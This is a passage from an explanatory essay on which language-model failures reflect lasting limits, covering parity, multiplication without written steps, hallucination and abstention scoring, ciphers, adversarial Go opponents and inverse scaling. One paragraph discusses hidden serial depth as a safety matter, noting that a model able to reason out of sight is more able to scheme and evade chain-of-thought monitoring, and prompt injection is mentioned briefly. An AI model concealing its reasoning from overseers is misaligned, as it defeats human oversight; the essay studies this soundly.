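is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 1011 has three ones, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. Parity is therefore in TC⁰, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with soft attention can do everything in TC⁰ if the lists of numbers they compute with may get longer as the input does. Chiang and Cholak (2022) even built a transformer of fixed size that recognises parity at every length, by setting its weights by hand.

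Training rarely finds such weights, perhaps because the answer depends on very small differences. An attention step can average over the string to give the network the fraction of ones. In a string of 1,000 digits, 500 ones give 0.500, 501 give 0.501 and 502 give 0.502, and the answer has to change from even to odd and back to even across those three values. Doubling the length of the string halves the differences.

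Training also cannot approach the solution gradually, because a network that ignores even one digit of a random string can do no better than guess. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explained this difficulty mathematically by showing that weights that make the output depend on every digit are isolated, and that small changes to them spoil the result.

Parity becomes easy when the model can write down, after each digit, whether the count so far is odd or even. The failure to compute it at every length without written steps looks like a limit on learnability, since weights that would work exist but ordinary training seldom produces them. The theorem about TC⁰ is irrelevant to this failure.

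### Multiplication without written steps

Threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply numbers of any length, so multiplication has never been proved impossible for a forward pass. Yet transformers also seemed unable to multiply long numbers in one go. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri and colleagues, described multiplication and similar tasks as graphs that link each partial result to the results that depend on it. GPT-4 did worse as these graphs got deeper.

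Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a way to train a model to do long multiplication without writing out the steps. They first trained GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights, to write out the steps. Then they removed the first few tokens of the steps from the training examples, trained the model some more, and repeated this until only the question and the answer remained.

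| Digits in each number | Ordinary training on answers | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

For comparison, GPT-4 got 4% of the four-digit problems right when it had to answer immediately after seeing five examples. With 11-digit numbers, the method could not train GPT-2 Small to drop all of the steps, though the model's accuracy stayed above 70% after it dropped some of them.

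Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a smaller network to see what ordinary training misses. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Digit k of the product, cₖ, comes from a running sum ĉₖ:

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁, cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋,

where rₖ is the carry. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408. With four-digit factors, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten small products, and the seventh on all 16.

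Their transformer had two layers, each with four attention heads, which are attention steps that run side by side. After ordinary training it got fewer than 1% of four-digit products completely right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. It soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. A network with 12 layers did no better. (GPT-2 Small also has 12 layers and reached 29% in the earlier study, perhaps because it had ten times as many examples and had already trained on ordinary text.)

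When Bai and colleagues gradually removed written steps, the two-layer network got every product in the test set right. Its first layer had learned to pair up digits and store information about each pair at different positions in the text. Its second layer then collected the pairs needed for the next digit. The network trained on answers alone did not learn to do this, and the middle digits of its answers hardly changed when some of the digits they depend on changed.

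Bai and colleagues then tested this explanation by training a new network without any written steps. They added a term to the training objective that penalised the network when a linear formula could not recover the running sum ĉₖ from its second layer. This change was enough for the network to reach 99% accuracy with the same two layers.

So multiplying four-digit numbers in one pass is a training gap. In 2023, before these methods were published, it would have been reasonable to call it a learnability limit. Larger models and more data had also been closing the gap. A model with two billion weights reached 95% on four-digit products through ordinary training. But both new methods require a developer to specify which intermediate results the network should compute, so she can use them only for tasks she already knows how to break into steps.

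These networks also multiply only numbers of the length they trained on. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, attributes this failure to the way researchers present the problem. Wei lays out the digits of two binary numbers as a grid and repeatedly applies a tiny network that looks only at neighbouring cells. The network had 321 weights and trained on numbers of up to 6 bits, but it made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Small transformers given the same grid learned single steps perfectly but failed on numbers longer than those in training.

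However, the setup makes the tiny network's task much easier. The grid already contains every product aᵢbⱼ, so the network only has to add them up, and its input includes a signal for whether each value is odd or even. It also repeats its step about n times, which gives it a depth that no single forward pass has. Wei's result is good evidence that the representation matters, but distant digits may still be an obstacle for a transformer that reads two numbers as text.

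### Models without their written steps

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory from perfect answers to average accuracy. It defines a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits can reach on it. If a transformer's chain of thought is deleted or replaced with filler tokens, the model has only a fixed number of passes left. On long enough inputs, its accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, regardless of how it was trained.

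Their main test was a version of the five-object puzzle in which each shuffle is equivalent to an even number of swaps. That leaves 60 possible orders, so a guess is right 1.7% of the time. The ceiling for long sequences is no better than a guess. (This must again depend on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, since a proof without that assumption would settle the open question.)

He and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 8 to 128 shuffles. Networks that wrote out a chain of steps solved every length, but when the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. Reinforcement learning did not change this. Networks trained to answer without a chain did well on short sequences, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Those with more layers handled longer sequences before this happened. Networks that wrote fewer steps than there were shuffles also failed.

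Larger open reasoning models, given the shuffles in words, also fell to chance accuracy without their chains of thought. On MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of math problems, the scores of models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights fell by 52 to 82 percentage points when the researchers erased the chain.

The losses on mathematics are weaker evidence of a limit than the results on shuffles. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems. A chain often states the answer before it ends, so erasing the chain can remove an answer the model had already found. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often the beginning already contained the answer. The models had also learned to rely on written steps and might do better with practice at answering directly. Deng and colleagues found that such practice helped on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems. Without written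 steps, Mistral 7B solved 38% after ordinary training and 51% after training that gradually removed the steps. It solved 68% when it wrote the steps out.

Better models do solve more short problems at once. In the same comparison, GPT-3.5 solved 3% of the word problems without written steps and GPT-4 solved 44%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the problems are short and a stronger model may need fewer successive steps for each. But greater size adds depth slowly. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how many simple operations can follow one another in a single pass of Google's Gemma 3 models. Adding four numbers takes two operations in a row, for instance, because two pairs can be added at the same time. For an input of T tokens, the upper bounds are

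4,370 + 8 log₂ T for the model with 1 billion weights, and 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for the one with 27 billion.

At the two models' maximum input lengths, the upper bounds on depth are 4,490 and 11,662 operations. The larger model has 27 times as many weights but only about 2.6 times the depth, and doubling its input length adds 20 operations. A trained model may use much less of the available depth.

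### A system that can write, loop and run code

A chatbot that writes out its reasoning and runs programs does not meet the premises of the theorem about TC⁰. With enough steps, such a system could in principle do anything a computer can. If it fails at a long puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi after writing thousands of tokens, the limited depth of a single pass does not fully explain the failure. Someone who cites the theorem should be able to say which part of the system had to answer in one pass, and why the task needs more depth than one pass provides.

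The theorem predicts that on a serial task, the number of steps these systems need has to grow with the input, whether the steps are text, loops or operations in a program. If a company limits every chain to a fixed number of tokens, the old limit returns for long enough inputs, because a fixed number of passes still has constant depth. He and colleagues saw signs of this in open models, which gained less from a chain of limited length as the list of shuffles grew. But it may take a very long input to reach the limit. At ten tokens per arrangement, 64,000 tokens are enough for 6,400 shuffles. A model that can run code needs to write only a few lines for any number of shuffles.

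The theorem matters more for components that answer in a single pass, such as a filter that approves or blocks a message. If the right decision depends on the result of a long serial calculation, the filter cannot redo that calculation. It may still be able to check one that someone else has written out, because it can compare each step with the one before and make all these comparisons in parallel.

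The limit can also be useful for safety. If a model cannot do long serial reasoning in one pass, it has to put some of that reasoning into its chain of thought, where people can look for signs of bad intentions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measures how well models solve easy mathematics problems without a chain of thought, because a model that can reason well out of sight is more likely to be able to scheme. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count only the depth between one readable step and the next. On this measure, a network that passes hidden numbers instead of words from step to step can be far deeper than an ordinary transformer.

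A model's hidden depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, is a Google model that refines a whole block of text over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its hidden depth at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what it passes from one round to the next, and at 1.1 times if they can.

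## Failures that have outlasted several generations of models

Few failures have been mathematically proven to be lasting limits, so people more often judge by the track record. If successive generations of larger, better-trained models all make the same kind of mistake, the design seems to be at fault. Confident false answers are a good test of this reasoning because they have persisted for years and researchers have a detailed theory of their cause.

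### Why a good predictor makes things up

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a *hallucination*. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from a simpler task, which is to tell valid statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take this test if we say that it accepts a statement whenever it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

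error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how poorly the model is calibrated. It compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with their actual share of the training text.

The proof adds up the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts many false statements also generates them often. If it rejects valid statements, it gives them less probability than they have in the training text, and apart from the small corrections in the formula, the difference must go to false statements.

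Suppose a model knows nothing about the birthdays of 1,000 people and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each. The probability of every statement then falls just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all and is wrong on the valid half of the test. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of guessing evenly among 365 dates.

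A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is very bad at predicting text in which people state birthdays. Pretraining rewards prediction and tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict better just by rescaling its probabilities.

This argument applies to any system fitted to a body of text, even one that isn't a transformer or doesn't predict one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues allow that an architecture can also add errors of its own. For example, a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it has no access to the word "She", so it cannot choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind".

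For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory makes a more specific prediction. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could memorise the facts it has seen once, but their share can be used to estimate how many facts it has never seen. Similarly, if 20 of the 100 birds on a birdwatcher's list are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is roughly 20%.

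The full bound subtracts a few corrections from the share s of facts seen once:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and a well-calibrated model, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while 100 million guarantee 18%.

These results assume that all the training text is true and that each fact has a single wording. They also build on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework counts a claim as true only if the source of the documents could contain it. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the claim is in fact true.

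If a birthday appears nowhere in the training data or the prompt, the model lacks the information, and no architecture can supply it. Making up a date is a separate failure, because the model could have answered "I don't know".

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not worked well because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

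They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. It should therefore answer only if it is more than 75% confident.

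The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns of the table below give points per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
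|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher if only right answers count, but it gives almost three times as many wrong ones. With either penalty, a model that declined every question would score higher than both. Nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have answered less often if someone had.

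The figures also show that a developer can make a model decline to answer far more often, even though most leaderboards still reward guessing. That incentive may explain why developers have not done more to reduce guessing.

### Stating the penalty in 2026

The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four frontier models with the rule in the prompt. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the models declined more questions as the threshold rose. Yet at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that never answers.

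Moon ran a similar test on four smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each at three stages of training. When they had to answer every question, they got 39% to 65% wrong. With the rule in the prompt and a threshold of 0.75, they declined only 20% of questions on average, with rates ranging from 5–6% for the versions of one model to 48–70% for those of another. All twelve versions scored below zero.

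Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or with "I abstain", and the average rate of declining jumped to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed that rate by less than one percentage point, so the jump was a response to the wording rather than a sign of caution.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't tell how likely they were to be right. To check, Moon showed them a candidate answer with its probability of being correct, such as 60%, and asked whether to give that answer under the stated rule. The models only had to compare two numbers, but they still barely reacted to the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly.

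*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a different mistake in a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident and the threshold was about 46%, it declined half the time, although under the rule it should have answered.

Moon also tested having a short program make the comparison for the model. Each model estimated how likely its own answer was to be true, and Moon corrected this estimate using questions with known answers before the program compared it with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly did better than the "I abstain" line. But the correction did not always work on other questions. When Moon derived it from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold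 of 0.75.

So these models have some usable information about their own reliability but fail to act on it, which is partly an elicitation failure. Training can also help. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models each trained for a single fixed penalty did better than a threshold applied from outside the model when penalties were high. A single model trained to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt responded only weakly. Failure to decline at one level of risk therefore looks fixable by training, but nobody seems to have a reliable way to train a model to follow any threshold it is given.

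All these error rates also depend on how answers are graded. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a correct answer can fail to match the answer key because the key omits a valid alternative name, so a mismatch does not prove that the model made something up.

### Is hallucination provably inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can avoid hallucinating, whatever its architecture, training or prompt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar claim about any system that learns in an open-ended domain.

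Xu and colleagues use diagonalisation, an old mathematical technique. They number all the models and all the possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they choose a correct answer to question n that differs from the answers of all of the first n models.

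In this proof, the "correct" answers are chosen to contradict the models' answers. If model 7 answers question 7 with "Paris", the correct answer is defined as something else. The definitions also allow only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output.

Xu and colleagues argue that however often a model declines to answer, once it answers any question outside its training data, there is some possible world in which that answer is wrong. This is true, but users need a model that is right in the actual world. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a database of facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It would be wrong in a world where 3 + 8 is not 11, but in ours it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues also accept that their theorem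 does not cover models that can look things up in an outside source.

A program can avoid errors by answering very little. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines how far the impossibility of eliminating hallucination still holds when a system may decline to answer. If a mathematical theory is consistent and rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no computer program can say "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, even if any answer is acceptable for the rest. A program that never errs must therefore decline some questions that have a definite answer. This obstacle doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, where an algorithm can settle every question. But the algorithm may need an impractical amount of time, which is why Xu and colleagues list addition-only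 arithmetic among the problems on which models will hallucinate.

A model that gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions may still be wrong very rarely. For instance, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone asks them. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm. Their theorem assumes nothing about patterns in language, so it probably requires an unrealistic amount of data. But it does show that the proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't establish how often a model will err.

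Even if the inevitability proof explained everyday hallucinations, it would give no reason to attribute them to the transformer, because it would apply equally to every other computer program that answers questions.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

A second persistent failure appears in tasks where the model needs no outside facts. In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The coded text fully determines the answer, so a model should decode an odd sentence as accurately as an ordinary one.

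*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on messages encoded by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded them far more accurately when the answer was a likely sentence than when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a rarer shift. It applied the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit more accurately than a formula of the same form that nobody uses.

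McCoy and colleagues predicted such effects by asking what problem the model was trained to solve. Assigning higher probability to common words helps a model predict text, and the model may keep doing this in tasks where word frequency is irrelevant.

Bayes' rule shows why this can be a good strategy on average. For two possible readings of a coded word,

odds of A over B = (how much better A fits the code) × (how much more common A is).

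Suppose the model decodes letters imperfectly and is choosing between "slay", which is correct, and "stay". Its decoding favours "slay" by 9 to 1, but "stay" is 50 times as common in text. Combined, these give odds of 50 to 9 in favour of "stay", so the model gets the word wrong. Over a large body of ordinary text, taking word frequency into account corrects more mistakes than it causes. If the model decoded every letter with certainty, word frequency would not affect its answer.

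This suggests that better step-by-step calculation should weaken the effect but may not remove it. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, with especially large gains on rare versions of familiar ones, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still less accurate when the answer was improbable, and it wrote longer chains of thought in those cases.

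OpenAI trained o1 to reason, so the improvement is evidence that training affects this failure. The remaining effect fits the theory, because o1 also began as a text predictor. But this doesn't prove that training to predict text is the only cause, since the old and new models probably also shared most of their design. The result is also from 2024, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in models released two years later.

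### Opponents who search for mistakes

The third failure concerns the board game Go, in which two players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Programs have been stronger than the best human players since the 2010s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo, a leading program, and the opponent won almost every game.

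Human amateurs could beat the opponent, but it beat KataGo by leading the program to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. People later learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first was training KataGo on positions from the attack, the second was training it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and the third was replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood opponents newly trained to beat the defended program.

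A program can be superhuman and still lose in this way because its win rate is an average. If x stands for a way the game might go, P(x) for how often ordinary opponents play it and f(x) for the program's chance of losing, then

average loss rate = Σ P(x) f(x), and worst-case loss rate = max f(x).

A game-playing program that loses in only one of a million equally common lines of play will lose to ordinary opponents once in a million games, on average. But an opponent who finds that line can play it every time and always win. Training the program on that line removes one weakness, but the opponent can then search for another, so the program's developers have to remove every weakness to make it safe from such an opponent.

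Ordinary testing finds rare weaknesses slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known kinds of failure grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At the rate they use for planning, finding ten more kinds requires observing about 220 times as many failures. They say the assumption fits a few published catalogues of errors, but nobody has measured the full curve. An attacker avoids much of this work by looking for new failures directly.

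Both players in Go see the whole board, so no information is missing. The game is finite, so perfect play exists in principle, though nobody knows whether a network of practical size could achieve it. For now the weakness looks like a learnability limit. The programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, so training may never correct a mistake that both sides overlook.

For this particular trick, people may understand something about rings of stones that the programs do not. But we do not know how many such tricks would work on people, because nobody has let an opponent practise for millions of games against a human player whose memory is reset after each one.

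Similar failures occur outside games. Song and colleagues report that GPT-3 largely failed standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, while newer models such as o1-mini solve many of them but can still fail after small changes to the wording. Language-model agents also face attackers, and researchers such as Shapira and colleagues regard the agents' mixing of instructions and data in one stream of text as a structural weakness.

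### What successive models have in common

Successive language models share the transformer architecture, pretraining on next-token prediction, much of the same internet text, and developers who compete on the same benchmarks. A failure that all of the models show could come from any of these, and seeing it in one more such model does not help to decide which. To find out, researchers have to change one factor and keep the rest the same.

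| Failure | Likely reason it persists | Evidence from changing something |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing a rare fact | The fact is missing from the training data | A source that contains the fact can supply it |
| Stating a falsehood instead of declining | Pretraining rewards likely text, and tests reward guesses | Training for a fixed penalty, or a threshold outside the model, can help |
| Doing worse when the right answer is improbable | The training objective, combined with imperfect calculation | Training to reason reduced the effect in o1 |
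| Losing at Go to a weak but specialised opponent | Training covers too few of the situations an attacker can create | Retraining and a new architecture stopped some known attacks but not new ones |

Architecture may still contribute to each of these failures. A different design might calculate more reliably and so depend less on which words are common, or might learn a more general rule about surrounded groups in Go. The most direct evidence comes from Go, where Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer and the weakness remained. This counts against the idea that convolutional networks were the cause. It doesn't show whether a third design would do better, or whether the vision transformer would have been more robust if it had not, like the convolutional networks, learned from self-play.

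If many capable people have tried to remove a failure and it is still there, the methods they tried are probably not enough. How much weight this deserves depends on what they tried. Researchers designed defences specifically for the Go programs and then attacked the defended programs again. The weakness survived, which is good evidence that it is hard to fix. Hallucination persisted through years in which most benchmarks gave a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", so its persistence is much weaker evidence of what a transformer could or couldn't learn to do.

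## Whether the diagnosis predicts which failures disappear

A diagnosis of a failure also predicts which change should remove it. We can check these predictions against trends across models of different sizes, attempts to repair known failures, and the track record of public claims that some failure would last.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models do better on most tasks, so the simplest forecast is that the next model will fail less often. In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, asked for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the answer key on at least 98% of the questions checked.

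In one task, the model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends in "heavy". Larger models increasingly preferred "fonder". In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model has to give its first digit. In a third, the model sees ten bets in which every good bet won and every bad one lost, then has to judge whether taking a bad bet that happened to win was the right decision. Larger models tended to say it was.

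McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. Text remembered from training can override the prompt, and a model can copy human mistakes from its training text. It can also do an easier task that resembles the real one, or learn a wrong rule from correct examples.

The trend soon changed direction on many of the tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell with size on only four of the 11 tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

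Their tentative explanation is that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can do the real one. Take the contest question "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. A model that misses the "not" will choose "dog". Suppose a model answers the real question in a share t of cases, answers the question without the "not" in a share d, and guesses in the rest. Then

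accuracy = t + (1 − t − d)/2.

| Invented model | Real question (t) | Question without "not" (d) | Guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Medium | 10% | 60% | 30% | 25% |
| Large | 80% | 10% | 10% | 85% |

In this example, the ability to handle "not" improves at every step, even while the score halves. A falling score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have lost an ability. One of the contest's logic tasks is an especially clear case, because the right answer to every question was "Yes". Small models scored near 100%, but so would a model that answers "Yes" to everything.

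A better prompt also helped. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example, accuracy no longer fell steadily on any of the four remaining tasks. When the example also included written reasoning, PaLM models of every size were almost perfect on the logic task. The larger models had more ability than the original test showed, though the example may have taught them what the question meant. But a task can remain unsolved after its trend reverses. On several tasks the largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest, and the best models were near chance on the questions with "not".

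McKenzie and colleagues knew the PaLM results when they published, and they used their four causes to predict which failures would last. They expected sufficiently capable models to stop being fooled by misleading examples and easier look-alike tasks. They found failures caused by remembered text and copied mistakes harder to predict. One failure they discussed was *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is only supposed to process. They thought this one would probably keep getting worse with scale because training did not mark who each piece of text came from, and they suggested that training with such marks could help.

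Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, later ran nine of the 11 tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the tasks with misleading examples, as McKenzie and colleagues had expected. All the models scored above 98% on the logic task, for which McKenzie and colleagues had left the forecast open. The nine tasks did not include prompt injection, but the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied in 2026 still could not reliably tell their owner's instructions from a stranger's. This supports the forecast that the problem would last, though it doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable.

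Here the proposed causes predicted the outcomes better than the trend lines did. Anyone who had extended the falling curves would have been wrong about most of the tasks within months.

### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scores

A score that stays at zero is hard to extrapolate. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If abilities appear this way, a long run of failures is weak evidence that the next model will fail too.

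Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score answers. As van Duijn and colleagues summarise the argument, an all-or-nothing score can jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model's errors on them are independent, and each new model halves the error rate per digit.

| Model | Error rate per digit | Average share of digits right | Whole answers right |
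|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 78% |

When a tester counts only whole answers, two models seem unable to do the task before scores rise rapidly, whereas counting correct digits shows progress from the start. The jump is still real for users, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

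Other researchers doubt that this explains every jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English, still showed breaks after the change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some smooth scores can improve even when a model is no better at answering the questions. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the right ones, so lower is better. Suppose two models ignore the questions, which have four options and evenly spread answers. The model that always puts 100% on A averages 1.5, while the one that always puts 25% on each option gets 0.75, half as much.

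The same paper relates abilities to a model's loss, its average error at predicting text, rather than to its size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that the researchers found some abilities appear once the loss falls below a certain point, even when measured with continuous scores. The review also describes a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. On their account, part of what looks like a new ability is a better response to the way the test presents the task.

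Partial credit is useful for forecasting but can also mislead. Bai and colleagues' small transformer got about 81% of the digits right in four-digit multiplication. If its errors had been independent, about 19% of its eight-digit products would have been completely right (0.81⁸), but fewer than 1% were, because the errors were concentrated in the middle digits. A tester should check whether accuracy is improving on the parts the model gets wrong, not only on average.

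### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Developers can also let a model reason for longer instead of making it larger. This usually helps, but Gema and colleagues built tasks on which it makes performance worse. In the simplest, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to work out how many fruits you have.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. Its reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the distracting numbers. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on this task. Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, several models gave more weight to sleep and stress and less to hours of study, even though study hours mattered more.

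Part of the association between longer reasoning and lower accuracy may run the other way, because a model might write more when its reasoning is already going wrong. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from DeepSeek-R1 without setting a length, then ranked them by length. With five distractors, accuracy dropped from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. It did not drop like this when they set the length through the prompt. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both tests, so for that model longer reasoning does seem to be a cause.

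These failures look easier to fix than an architectural limit would be. Worked examples largely removed the problem with the grades. Telling Claude Opus 4 that it need not use its whole allowance reduced the harm on a similar counting task with pieces of code as distractors. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that an audio model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, its accuracy rose with longer reasoning, reaching 76.5%.

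More reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that longer reasoning does not reliably help on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. It also cites a 2026 result in which accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer, partly because errors accumulate. So anyone who expects extra computing time to fix a failure needs a reason to think the model lacks time, rather than knowledge or a sense of what is relevant.

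Gema and colleagues also found that models mostly did not do worse on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks when they reasoned for longer. A failure can therefore become more common with larger models and less common with longer reasoning.

### A hint as a forecast of repair

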